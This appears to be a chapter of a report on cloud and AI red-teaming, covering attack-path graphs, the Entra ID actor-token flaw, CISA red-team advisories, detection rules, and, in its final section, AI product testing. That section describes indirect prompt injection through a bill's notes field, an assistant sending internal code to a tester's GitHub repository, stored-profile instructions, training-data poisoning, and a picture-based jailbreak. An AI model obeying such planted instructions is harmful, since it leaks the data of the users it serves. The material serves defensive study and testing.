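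When testers label each step with its ATT&CK number, defenders can look up which records should show it and which countermeasures apply. In January, MITRE (2026) and partners including Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase published a mapping from a standard list of cloud security controls to ATT&CK techniques. The labels change, so a report should give the ATT&CK version it used. In the April edition of its *Updates* (2026), MITRE split the tactic "defense evasion" into "stealth" and "defense impairment", and someone comparing this year's test with last year's could mistake the new labels for new behaviour.

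In its guidance, FedRAMP names the ATT&CK tactics as goals for a penetration test, but accepts that testers can't pursue all of them on every service and asks them to explain their choice. This is a more sensible use of ATT&CK than counting the techniques a company can detect and reporting the percentage. The Cloud Security Alliance treats "We're at 78%" as a warning sign, because one technique can take many forms and a tool that catches one form may miss the others.

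A list of techniques also doesn't show how an attacker combined them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking against the ATT&CK catalogue. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted the catalogue. But the user they scored as most dangerous, who ran an espionage campaign against governments and critical infrastructure, used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of users with medium scores. The difference was that this user had an AI agent chain the techniques together and choose each next step. Attacks on cloud infrastructure were uncommon in this data, but the order of steps probably matters at least as much in those attacks, because an attacker in a cloud advances largely by combining permissions.

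### Attack paths as a graph

Testers can represent those combinations as a directed graph, in which arrows (edges) connect identities and resources (nodes). An arrow from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can use the second, usually because of a permission. An attack path is a chain of arrows from the foothold to the target.

Larkspur has an employee and an outside contractor who can both edit the build instructions. It also has an old mail application, which it installed years ago to send newsletters and gave permission to read every mailbox. Nobody sends newsletters with it any more, but the employee still manages it and could issue a new password for it. One of the mailboxes belongs to an administrator, who can reset her password for the customer data store through a link sent by email. That gives three paths:

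- Employee → build service → deployment role → data store
- Contractor → build service → deployment role → data store
- Employee → old mail application → administrator's mailbox → data store

After the red team's report, Larkspur's engineers remove the build service's right to use the deployment role. This closes both paths through the build service, so the contractor can no longer reach the data store, but the employee still can through the mail application. If the testers only repeat their original attack, it will fail, and Larkspur may conclude that the data is safe from anyone who takes over the employee's account. The testers should instead check whether any path to the data store remains.

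Removing one arrow would not have been enough, because the employee's two paths have none in common. Larkspur has to cut both paths, and one takes much more work than the other. The engineers can delete the mail application, but the build service needs some way to install new versions, so they must replace the right they removed with a narrower one, such as permission to install only releases that a second person has approved.

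A real cloud is harder to draw because some permissions allow their holder to add arrows. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed the more than 14,000 operations that AWS offers and found five ways for an identity to acquire permissions it doesn't have:

- It asks the cloud to grant them.
- It gets another service to make the change on its behalf.
- It joins a group, or forms some similar link, that brings the permissions with it.
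- It runs code as an identity that has them, as the red team did with the build service.
- It creates or resets the credentials of such an identity, as the employee could with the mail application.

Their program, also named TAC, searches for paths by spreading permissions through the graph. Let A(v) be the set of permissions that identity v holds. In each round, v also receives the permissions of every identity u that it can act as:

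A′(v) = A(v) ∪ ⋃ A(u)

The program repeats this until a round changes nothing. At Larkspur, before the repair, the build service would gain permission to read the data store in the first round, and the employee and contractor in the second. If the attacker's identity has gained a permission that allows a new arrow, the program adds the arrow and spreads the permissions again. It reports a path when the attacker's identity gains the permission the attacker wants.

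Hu and Khurshid illustrate the method with the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed the records of more than 100 million customers. In their model, the attacker controlled a server whose role could take on a second role that could read the stored data. A person looking at the right two roles would see this short path, but longer ones are easier to miss. Hu and Khurshid tested three existing tools on 500 invented configurations, each containing at least one path, and the tools missed 12%, 20% and 26% of them. All three also failed on two real company configurations with paths of five or more steps. TAC found every path.

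Two real configurations are too few to show how often the older tools fail in practice. A language model wrote the invented configurations, partly from the same AWS documentation that Hu and Khurshid used to build TAC, which may have made them easier for TAC. The comparison does show that a clean result from one of these tools may just mean that the tool doesn't model the relevant kind of arrow. TAC has the same limitation. It analyses AWS permissions, so it wouldn't find Larkspur's path through the mail application, which depends on a password link in an inbox.

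The security company Skyhawk reports a similar failure at a financial services firm. According to *Skyhawk AI Red Team seizes AWS organisation in seconds* (Lagonsin, 2026), Skyhawk's AI started with a low-privilege role and took control of all the firm's AWS accounts in a simulated attack. The firm had deliberately granted every permission on the route, and a conventional attack graph had shown no route. Skyhawk sells the product that succeeded, and the article doesn't give the steps, so readers can't tell whether a better graph would have found the route. Permissions that are reasonable individually can still combine to give an attacker too much access, as they do at Larkspur.

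A large organisation may have billions of attack paths, according to SpecterOps (2026), which makes the path-mapping tool BloodHound. This is less serious than it sounds, because the number of paths can multiply with each step. If 1,000 employees can each edit the build instructions, and the build service can use ten roles that read the data store, there are 10,000 paths to the data store. Removing the build service's right to use those roles cuts them all. Ranking the arrows on the map by how many paths use them is therefore more useful than counting the paths.

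Even that ranking treats all paths as equally likely. Attackers take the path that works, which, as SpecterOps points out, isn't necessarily the shortest. What works depends on the credentials they can find and which systems are monitored. A red team can find out which paths work by trying the most likely ones. It should run the search again after each repair because, as Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) puts it, "close one path, attackers move to the next".

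### Flaws that cross between tenants

Larkspur can repair all three paths because it created them. It decided who could edit the build instructions and what the mail application could read. These mistakes are customer misconfigurations. A flaw in the provider's own platform can be worse because it may let one tenant into another regardless of the victim's settings. On the graph, such a flaw is an arrow from a stranger's tenant into Larkspur's that Larkspur can't see or remove.

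Microsoft had such a flaw in Entra ID, the service that signs people in to Microsoft 365, Azure and many other companies' products. The Dutch security researcher Mollema found it and explained how two faults combined in *One Token to rule them all* (September 2025).

One fault was in the design of "actor tokens", which Microsoft's services used to make requests to each other on a user's behalf. A service with an actor token could name any user, without proof that the user had asked for anything. The token was valid for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it. It also bypassed the rules that customers set for sign-ins, such as a ban on unknown devices.

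The other fault was in an old interface for managing Entra ID. It accepted actor tokens but didn't properly check which tenant they came from. With a token from his own test tenant, Mollema could act as any user in another tenant, including a Global Administrator, who can control everything there. He believes the flaw exposed every tenant except probably those in the separate clouds Microsoft runs for some countries.

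An intruder could have read a company's list of users, its groups and its security settings without leaving a record in that company's logs. Changes usually did leave a record, but a real administrator appeared to have made them. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, gives it the maximum severity of 10. Microsoft told the news site The Stack that it had found no evidence of abuse. Customers can't check this themselves, because the old interface didn't give them a log of who had read what.

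A routine penetration test of Larkspur could not have found the flaw, mainly because testers look for weak settings, excessive permissions and errors in Larkspur's code, and the flaw was in none of these. Mollema notes that no setting could have protected even a carefully hardened tenant.

The testers would also have lacked permission to enter another company's tenant. Larkspur could have set up a second tenant to test this, much as Mollema tested the flaw on tenants he had access to. But few companies would pay for that when they want to know whether their own invoices are safe.

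Ordinary testers also had little reason to look there, since Microsoft had not documented the tokens. Mollema came across them while studying how companies connect their own email servers to Microsoft's cloud. While preparing conference talks, he tried variations of the tokens and changed the tenant identifier in one, expecting a refusal. The error message instead suggested that the token was valid and only the user was missing. He tried again with a user who existed in the other tenant and received the data. Weissman had advised testers in the 1990s to suspect the places where two components meet. This flaw was in such a place, but it took someone who had spent years studying the interface to think of the test.

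Microsoft was much better placed to find the flaw, because it had the source code and knew which services accepted the tokens. It was already removing this kind of access, as Kannan (2025) described in *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* six days before Mollema reported the flaw. More than 200 engineers had dealt with over 1,000 cases where one application could reach customers' content in another without showing that it was acting for a user. The work was part of the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's company-wide security programme, and Practical 365 observes that the flaw went undetected throughout that programme.

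Mollema reported the flaw to Microsoft on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft had corrected the faulty check worldwide by July 17. In August it also stopped customers' applications from obtaining actor tokens for the old interface. Mollema complains that Microsoft has not said how many of its services still use such tokens.

Providers can commission tests that cross tenants, and FedRAMP's guidance requires them. The provider gives the assessors two complete customer tenants on the live system (FedRAMP doesn't accept a development copy), and they try to break into one from the other. Even so, assessors who knew only the documented interfaces could have run this test on Entra ID and missed the actor tokens, so the provider also has to tell them about its internal protocols.

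Larkspur can't test for the next flaw of this kind, but its red team could simulate an attacker who has used one to get in through the provider. The team would start an assumed-breach test with a Global Administrator's account. The test would show whether anybody notices a new administrator and whether the backups survive when the attacker controls every account in the tenant.

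## How defenders detect and contain a red team

When a red team creates an administrator account in Larkspur's tenant, the cloud records it. The record helps only if a person or a program picks it out from the day's other records, works out what it means and cuts the intruder off. A red-team exercise tests all of these steps, and a company can be good at some and bad at others.

### From log entry to removal of access

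Larkspur's red team used the deployment role to read a planted invoice in the live data store. If Larkspur's defences work, the request produces a log entry with the time, the identity, the file and the source network address. Larkspur has to set this up in advance. Cloud providers generally log changes to a customer's resources by default, but customers often have to switch on, and pay for, logs of who read which file.

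A program then compares the entry with Larkspur's detection rules, which are conditions that describe suspicious activity. The relevant rule here is "the deployment role reads customer data". It is a good rule because the role exists to install software and has no ordinary reason to open an invoice. To write rules like this, Larkspur needs a baseline, a description of what each account and machine normally does.

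The match produces an alert, which has a severity rating and goes into a queue in the SOC. In triage, an analyst decides whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. She sees that no release was due, finds that somebody changed the build instructions eleven minutes earlier, and calls the engineer whose account made the change. She calls instead of emailing because an intruder with access to the engineer's account could answer an email.

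The engineer knows nothing about the change, so the analyst begins containment, which means stopping the intruder from doing more. She suspends the engineer's account and pauses the build service. Larkspur can't release software while the service is paused, so she needs the authority to halt releases at two in the morning.

Removing the intruder's access takes longer. Larkspur has to revoke tokens as well as change the engineer's password, because the intruder may hold a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without another sign-in and can last for weeks. Larkspur also has to delete the extra build step and search the logs for everything the stolen identities created or changed, which may include new accounts or keys.

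If the red team reports only that nobody detected it, Larkspur won't know what to fix. A missing log entry calls for changing settings, while an unread alert may call for more staff or fewer alerts. After the exercise, the testers and the SOC should review the attack together and record how far along this chain each action got.

### Why most alerts are false

Defenders can judge a set of detection rules by its recall, the share of malicious events that raise an alert, and its precision, the share of alerts that come from malicious events. A set of rules can have high recall but very low precision because attacks are so rare compared with ordinary work.

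Suppose Larkspur's systems log a million events a day, ten of them malicious. Its detection rules catch 99% of malicious events and raise a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events per day | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Alerts per day | 9.9 | about 1,000 | about 1,010 |

Precision = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

About 99 in every 100 alerts are false, even though the rules correctly ignore about 99.9% of harmless events. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. If each alert takes five minutes to check, a day's alerts take 84 hours, so Larkspur, which has 150 employees in total, would need more than ten analysts to check them.

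Better recall would hardly help, because even if the rules caught all ten malicious events, only about 1% of alerts would be real. But if Larkspur cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, it would have about 110 alerts a day, and 9% of them would be real.

Larkspur can even accept some loss of recall, because an intrusion usually produces several malicious events and the SOC needs to catch only one of them early enough. If the rules caught each of ten events independently with probability one half, they would miss all ten about once in a thousand intrusions. Real misses aren't independent, since an intruder whose tools the rules don't cover may evade every rule. Even so, a rule that produces hundreds of false alarms a day and catches little that other rules miss probably does more harm than good.

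### "A Tale of Two SOCs"

On August 25, 2026, CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs* (advisory AA26-237A), an account of two red-team exercises it ran at the same time with similar methods. CISA didn't name the organisations, referring to them only as Organisation A, which is in the government services sector, and Organisation B, a water utility.

At Organisation A, the team found a web application that still accepted the default passwords for several built-in accounts. The team used the application to send phishing emails from an internal address and gained control of four workstations, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two faulty settings then let the team take control of the whole domain. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) explains that one setting let ordinary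 users register up to ten computer accounts, and the other let any user request a certificate, a digital proof of identity, in somebody else's name. The team registered a computer and obtained certificates for privileged accounts.

The team then gained further access mostly by searching for credentials. It found readable passwords on an administrator's workstation, saved database connection files, and AWS access keys with no expiry date. It used these to reach three of the organisation's sensitive business systems.

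In the cloud, the team looked for applications with excessive permissions and found one that could read and write employees' email. It moved to the application owner's computer, stole a token and used it to add a new secret, a password for software, to the application. The team could then sign in as the application and read the security operations center's (SOC's) email to see whether anyone had noticed the attack. It also recorded keystrokes and screens on the SOC's workstations (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*).

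Organisation A's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches each computer for suspicious behaviour, raised alerts about the red team's activity, but nobody noticed the attack. The software rated the activity as low or medium severity, and the alerts were mixed in with thousands of false alarms from ordinary business. Many of the false alarms had higher ratings, so an analyst working in order of severity would have reviewed those before reaching the real attack.

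Organisation A also had several SOCs with different EDR products. Their staff couldn't see one another's alerts and, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, didn't talk to one another or to the people who owned the systems. The defenders investigated one real alert, about a server that ran SCCM, Microsoft's system for installing software across an organisation's computers. They couldn't find out who owned the server or what it did, and closed the alert as a false alarm. An intruder who controls such a server can run programs on every machine it manages, so the defenders should have escalated an alert they couldn't explain. But the analysts had no written procedure for escalation, and according to Paganini they usually waited when a case was unclear.

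At Organisation B, the team sent targeted emails and three employees clicked a malicious link. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes that each of the three infections raised a medium-severity alert, a rating no higher than that of some alerts Organisation A had ignored. The alerts were triggered by a program loading an unexpected code library. SOC staff investigated and cut the three workstations off from the network after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. They then worked with the engineers to wipe and reinstall the machines before returning them to their users.

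That ended the team's access, and CISA continued with an assumed breach. The organisation's control group, whose members CISA calls trusted agents, ran the team's program on an ordinary internal computer. From there the team found the password of a service account in a plain-text configuration file. The account had far more rights than it needed over a domain controller, one of the servers that check sign-ins. With those rights, the team copied the secrets the domain uses to verify identities and could then impersonate any user.

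The team also found a way towards the plant's operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It reached a gateway machine between the office network and the plant, but the gateway couldn't connect to the internet, so the team's program couldn't receive instructions. The SOC noticed the activity and quarantined the machine. The team never entered the control systems.

The utility's cloud was less well defended. The team signed in through a computer account that linked the internal domain to Microsoft's cloud and didn't require a second login check. It then found a disabled user account that owned an application with permission to read, write and send email for every employee. The team re-enabled the account and added a secret to the application, which let it open any mailbox from the public internet. The utility's tools flagged an unusual volume of requests and the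 program the team used to map the cloud, and an automated alert blocked one suspicious sign-in. But Paganini reports that the two flags came only after the team was inside the cloud.

Expert Insights also reports that neither organisation had a mature procedure for revoking stolen tokens. An intruder could therefore have kept reading email with a token copied from an infected laptop, even after either SOC had isolated the laptop.

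Criminals exploit the same kind of weakness and have begun to automate it. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub for application secrets and then to use the applications inside the victims' tenants. In December, CISA called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents, according to Eddy's *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026). The utility's slowest isolation took 20 minutes, which may be too long against an attacker that works without pausing.

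### Limits of the comparison

Paganini attributes the different outcomes entirely to detection and response. WaterISAC, the American water sector's body for sharing security information, says in *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) that the utility did well because its staff knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, not because it had a bigger budget. Both explanations are plausible, but two organisations are too few to establish either. They weren't chosen at random, and they may differ in size, equipment and experience as well as in how their SOCs work.

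The attacks also began differently. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that Organisation A's employees received phishing emails from an internal address, which people and filters are more inclined to trust. The utility faced a targeted email campaign without that advantage. Each organisation faced only one such attempt, and the utility's SOC might have done worse on a busier day.

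Organisation A lost its domain to an attacker who had broken in, while the utility lost its domain only after its own staff had let the team back in. A determined intruder would have sent more emails, so the utility still needed to know what would happen if one got through. Its defenders had just caught an attack, so they may have been more watchful than usual during the second half of the exercise.

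The best evidence about Organisation A comes from what CISA's team found there, not from the comparison with the utility. The team could read the SOC's messages and see the alerts arrive without anyone responding, and it learned why the analysts had dismissed the server alert. Organisation A can fix those faults whether or not they explain the utility's success.

### Failures that recur in CISA's assessments

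CISA seldom publishes its red team's results, but it has described three earlier assessments in detail. Together with the two from 2026, they cover five organisations:

| Advisory | Organisation | First access | Defenders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA23-059A | Large operator of critical infrastructure | Targeted emails | None, even when the team tried to provoke one |
| AA24-193A | Federal agency | Unpatched web server and, separately, a phishing email | The team stayed undetected for five months |
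| AA24-326A | Operator of critical infrastructure | Program left behind after an earlier security test | Cut off much of the team's access, after CISA had reported the way in |
| AA26-237A | Organisation A, government services | Phishing from an internal address | Left alerts unanswered |
| AA26-237A | Organisation B, water utility | Targeted emails | Isolated three workstations within 20 minutes |

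In the earliest case, from 2022, the team emailed seven employees, built rapport with some of them and invited them to a virtual meeting. Two clicked through to the team's program. CISA (2023) judged the organisation's security mature, but the team took over its domain, moved between its sites and reached machines next to both target systems. An extra login check kept the team out of one target, and the team ran out of time before it could try its plan for the other.

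That plan relied on a mistake by the organisation, which trusted a block of about 65,000 internet addresses because its security staff used cloud machines there. The addresses belonged to the cloud provider, which rented them to anyone, so the team obtained one.

CISA may test federal systems for weaknesses without notice or a request from the agency. Its SILENTSHIELD exercise at one federal agency took about eight months of 2023, and the team worked in secret for the first five. A former employee had left a file of passwords on an open network drive, and two of the passwords, unchanged for more than eight years, opened highly privileged accounts. CISA found that the agency's EDR software had caught several of the team's tools, including the first phishing program, but that the SOC didn't always read those alerts as part of its daily routine. A bug in the team's software also sent 8 gigabytes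 of traffic out of the network in one afternoon, and the agency's tools didn't flag it.

Some of the agency's system administrators became suspicious and investigated for weeks without telling the SOC, while the red team watched them and moved its programs elsewhere. Staff also discussed their investigations through accounts on the domain the red team controlled. Organisation A's SOC made the same mistake three years later by relying on email that the intruder could read. Defenders should set up a separate channel for discussing intrusions before one occurs.

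In the third assessment, the team first emailed 13 people and persuaded one of them to run its programs, but a security product it didn't know about blocked the programs. According to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the product raised an alert that nobody read. The team then searched the organisation's public servers and found a web shell, a small program that runs whatever commands a visitor sends it. The defenders hadn't known it was there, and the control group believed an outsider had left it while taking part in the organisation's vulnerability reporting programme.

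The software with the underlying flaw was out of date, and the organisation's security staff had warned management about it, but management accepted the risk. The staff later put a firewall in front of the software but ran it only in monitoring mode, so it recorded attacks without blocking them.

CISA considered the flaw dangerous enough to report at once. The defenders took the website off the internet but left the server running, and they declared an incident a week later. Over the following weeks they cut the red team back to four machines. They spotted one intrusion because somebody was using an administrator's key at unusual times and for unusually long periods, which a baseline of normal use makes it possible to detect. The server involved managed many others, and shutting it down in a real attack would have interrupted hundreds of systems. Larkspur should decide in advance which services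 it is willing to stop and who may stop them, because an analyst facing that choice alone will probably hesitate.

In all five organisations, the red team found passwords or keys that anyone who reached the right file could read. Three organisations had alerts about the red team that nobody read or acted on. At the federal agency and Organisation A, separate teams had information that they didn't share. Most of these problems aren't technically difficult, and a company could look for them without hiring a red team.

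These five cases don't show how common the failures are elsewhere. CISA chooses which assessments to publish, presumably for their lessons, and four of the five organisations asked to be tested. CISA may publish fewer such reports in future. Starks says that contractors on its red team left in 2025, although the agency denied laying off the team itself. Alger reports in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that CISA is also cutting back other support for critical infrastructure.

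### Turning a missed technique into a tested rule

A purple-team exercise lets a company fix its detection one technique at a time. Larkspur can delete its old newsletter application, but suppose it also has a backup program that needs to read every mailbox. During the red-team exercise, the attackers added a secret to that program, as CISA's team did with applications at both organisations in 2026, and nobody noticed.

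The attacker and the defender first write down which log should record the new secret, which rule should match it and who should receive the alert. Then the attacker adds another secret while the defender watches. The log entry appears within a minute, so logging works, but Larkspur has no rule that examines the entry.

The defender writes a detection rule that raises an alert whenever anybody adds a secret to any application. Before switching it on, she runs it against the past 90 days of logs and gets 60 alerts, all from routine renewals. The SOC would soon start ignoring a rule like that. She narrows it to applications that can read every mailbox, and excludes renewals by the account that normally carries them out. The new version gives two alerts in 90 days, both for changes that somebody should have checked anyway.

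The attacker repeats the action and the alert arrives. He then tries it with a different tool, a different employee's account, and finally the renewal account, which the rule excludes. The last attempt raises no alert. The defender could remove the exclusion and accept more false alarms, but she instead adds a second rule that raises an alert when the backup program signs in from an unfamiliar address. An intruder who steals the renewal account may still get past the first rule, but using the secret from an unfamiliar address would trigger the second.

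Staff at the federal agency CISA tested studied one of the red team's programs and wrote detection rules that found several similar ones but missed everything the team had built with six other toolkits. Another rule looked for files with the name of a well-known hacking tool, but an attacker can easily rename a file. The agency had also excluded whole folders from monitoring and kept the list of exclusions where any user could read it, so the team knew where to put its programs. CISA recommended rules based on behaviour, such as the creation of a new service on a computer, because an attacker can change tools more easily than the steps an attack requires.

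After the secret phase, the red team spent three months working openly with the agency. It refused to hand over the names of its files or the machines it had used, because the staff could have searched for those and learned little. The staff instead had to build their own detections and test them against what the team had done. CISA reports that the agency responded measurably faster to known techniques and uncovered previously unknown activity.

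Some detection gaps are easy to fix once someone finds them. In the 2024 advisory AA24-326A, CISA describes 13 actions the red team took to try to provoke a response after finishing its covert attack. In one, the team created accounts and gave them control of the domain. The organisation already had an alert for this, but somebody had disabled it. After staff switched it on, the team repeated the action, and the control group sent back a screenshot of the alert.

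Other actions met only a partial defence. Blocking an action without investigating it lets an intruder try again. When the team tried to send out a gigabyte of fake sensitive data, a filter probably blocked the transfer. The team then succeeded by sending the data in 100-megabyte pieces, and the organisation did not block the destination until hours later. When the team created a local administrator account on a workstation, an automatic process removed the account's privileges, but the defenders received no alert.

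The team also ran fake ransomware, which displays a demand for money without encrypting anything, on nine employees' computers. Two of the nine reported it. A third repeatedly closed the program and kept working. The two reports were enough for the defenders to identify every affected machine, so training a few more people to report suspicious activity might help as much as adding another detection rule.

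CISA advises companies to test this way for every ATT&CK technique in its advisories, checking each security product against it and adjusting staff and procedures as well as software. Larkspur should save each test and rerun it whenever the rule, the logs or the cloud service changes, because the disabled alert shows how easily a rule can stop working unnoticed. These repeated tests are well suited to automation, which Amazon uses to test its own rules.

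### What a company loses when its defenders know

The defender in Larkspur's purple-team exercise was waiting for the alert. A tired analyst might not open it among a thousand others, or might not feel authorised to shut down the backups. Those steps failed at Organisation A, even though its EDR software raised the alarm.

Even a small hint changes the result of an exercise. In the assessment with the web shell, the defenders detected much of the team's activity on the organisation's Linux servers, but only after CISA had officially notified them of the entry point. They deserve some credit for tracing the activity from there, but the result is weak evidence of how long the team could have stayed without the notice. CISA was still right to send it, since a real intruder could have used the same web shell.

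Later in that assessment, the control group had the defenders keep reporting what they saw but stop blocking it, so that the red team could go further and expose more weaknesses. The organisation gave up a test of its containment, much as the water utility gave up its successful defence when it let CISA's team back in. A client with a limited budget may well prefer to see the later stages of an attack, provided it has already recorded how its defenders handled the earlier ones.

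Regular exercises can also train defenders to recognise the testers. The federal agency's staff had become used to catching the particular techniques of its internal red teams, and CISA's unfamiliar methods got past nearly all their detections. Larkspur could change testing firms from time to time, or ask the same firm to imitate a different attacker.

A sensible order is for the red team to begin in secret and work with the defenders afterwards, as CISA did with the agency. If Larkspur started with the purple-team exercise, it would lose the chance to see how the SOC performs without help. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* recommends judging these exercises by how well the defenders detect, contain and remove the red team, which a count of vulnerabilities doesn't measure.

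A few weeks after the joint work, Larkspur's red team should add one more secret to the backup program at three in the morning, telling only the control group. If the new rule works, an alert will reach the SOC within minutes, and the control group will then wait to see whether anyone calls.

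## How AI products are tested

Larkspur's red team reached the planted invoice through the build service without touching the company's AI assistant. But the assistant can also look up invoices, and a fraudster could attack it by typing ordinary English into a chat window. Testing it requires most of the usual penetration testing skills. Testers also have to deal with a component that may follow instructions in almost any text it receives and may respond differently to the same text an hour later.

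### The parts an attacker can reach

The assistant consists of a language model, which only produces text, and ordinary software that does everything else. When a customer asks a question, the software assembles one long text for the model, containing Larkspur's system instructions, which apply to every conversation, followed by notes from earlier conversations, any invoices that seem relevant, and the question. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as the invoice search. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text, and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer.

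| Part | At Larkspur | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model it rents from an AI company | Talk it out of its rules, or tamper with it before delivery |
| System instructions | Standing orders for the assistant | Get the assistant to reveal or ignore them |
| Retrieved documents | Invoices and help pages | Plant instructions where the assistant will look |
| Memory | Notes on each customer from earlier conversations | Plant an instruction that returns in every later conversation |
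| Tools | Invoice search and email | Send data out, or exploit a flaw in the tool's code |
| Credentials | The assistant's workload identity and tokens | Steal them, or use access that the task doesn't need |
| Host | The servers and code libraries that run the software | Exploit an ordinary flaw, such as an outdated library |

In 2025 Mandiant found weaknesses in several of these parts when it attacked its clients' AI products. According to the March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), one application let testers alter another user's profile by changing a user ID. They stored an instruction in the profile, and the AI agent emailed them that user's private data at each login. In several products, the box where customers typed an order number passed database commands straight to the order system. One chatbot cleaned up hostile web code before displaying it, but when the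 testers asked it to summarise the application's log, it loaded the raw code into a browser on the server, which gave them access to other cloud resources.

A company can easily prepare for the wrong attacks. One of Mandiant's clients told its security staff to prepare for theft of its model and poisoning of its training data. But the client rented its model over the internet, as Larkspur does, so it had no model or training data of its own to attack.

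Poisoning is a real risk for companies that adapt models themselves. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned training data or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) can cause a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Larkspur has to rely on its supplier to prevent this and to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

### How text in a document becomes an action

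One of Larkspur's customers is a bakery. Suppose the assistant can read the bakery's bills from suppliers and send email on the owner's behalf. A fraudster sends the bakery a bill and, in the notes field, instructs the assistant to email the bakery's customer list to an outside address.

1. The owner asks the assistant which bills are due this week.
2. The software finds the fraudster's bill and adds it, notes included, to the text for the model.
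3. The model receives Larkspur's instructions, the owner's question and the fraudster's sentence as one stream of text. Developers train models to give some sources more weight than others, but the training isn't reliable. This time the model requests the email tool.
4. The software checks whether the owner may read the customer list and send email. She may, so it runs the tool.
5. The model returns to the question and lists the bills that are due.

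The fraudster never signed in. His instruction ran with the owner's permissions, so Larkspur's log shows a permitted request from her session. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection because he put the instruction in a document instead of typing it to the assistant.

Larkspur could stop the attack at several points. The software could leave out the notes field, refuse to email addresses the owner has never used, or ask her before sending anything. A test of the model alone covers only the third step and can mislead. Larkspur may worry about an attack that can't happen if the model obeys the sentence but the product has no email tool. The model may also refuse in the laboratory but obey inside the product, where Larkspur's instructions tell it to act on what it finds in bills.

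Mandiant's newer tests include a chain of this kind that began with a direct request instead of a hidden one. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a client whose internal assistant managed its code repositories. The testers told the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for their own repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The assistant copied sensitive internal code and sent it there. The client had restricted the assistant to approved sites, but these included GitHub, where anyone can open an account. The testers were telling the truth about the test, but the assistant couldn't check this, and a criminal could have typed the same thing.

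Pogorelec reports that Mandiant still finds prompt injection to be a primary way into companies' AI systems, along with wrong file permissions and weak access controls. The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a criminal group, TeamPCP, that also used prompt injection to manipulate AI coding assistants and AI security scanners. In another intrusion, a coding assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned. The attacker then spread a self-copying program through about 100 of the victim company's code repositories.

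*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition that rewarded participants for making an AI agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in its final answer. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model.

Experiments on four models in *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) suggest that an attack is more likely to stay hidden if the agent returns to the user's task after obeying the injection. An attack designed to make the agent return produced the highest rate of hidden successes. The experiments covered only single exchanges, and a user might notice something later in a longer conversation. Testers should still check the record of the agent's tool use for successful attacks, since its answer may look ordinary.

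### Microsoft's tests of 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested over 100 generative AI products in more than 80 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. About three-quarters of the products were therefore software built around a model.

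The team describes each finding with the same five headings, which it calls its threat model: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The actor doesn't have to be hostile. Two of the published cases show how much the headings can cover:

| | Video-processing application | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A hostile user | A user in distress |
| Method | Scan the application's services, then upload a malicious video file | Hold long conversations as someone who is grieving or thinking of self-harm |
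| Weakness | An outdated video library | Inadequate safety training |
| Impact | Access to internal systems and higher privileges | Harm to the user's mental health |

The video application had an ordinary server flaw called server-side request forgery. The application used an old version of FFmpeg, a free program for handling video, and a specially made file could make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chose. The server could reach internal systems that outsiders can't contact directly, and it passed details of them back to the attacker. In a cloud, one of those systems may be the service that issues tokens to workload identities. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. The attack didn't require tricking a language model, so a tester who only typed prompts would have missed the flaw.

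Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from the operations:

1. **Start from the harm.** Testers should ask what the product can do and where people will use it, then work backwards to the possible attacks. A model that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same model helping somebody write fiction.
2. **Simple attacks usually work.** Academic researchers often calculate an attack from the model's internal workings, which few real attackers can see. The team got one model to comply with requests it usually refused by writing them on a picture.
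3. **A benchmark is no substitute.** A fixed set of questions is good for comparing models, but covers only harms that somebody has already thought of. The team found a newer one by connecting a model to speech software and building an automated telephone scammer.
4. **Automation covers more ground.** The team could no longer test everything by hand.
5. **People are still necessary.** Models can recognise hate speech, but judging a dangerous answer about medicine takes a specialist.
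6. **Harmful content is common and hard to measure.** It is probably worse when an innocent user receives it by accident than when somebody has worked to extract it.
7. **Language models amplify old security flaws and add new ones.** Testers have to look for both.
8. **The work is never finished.** The realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth.

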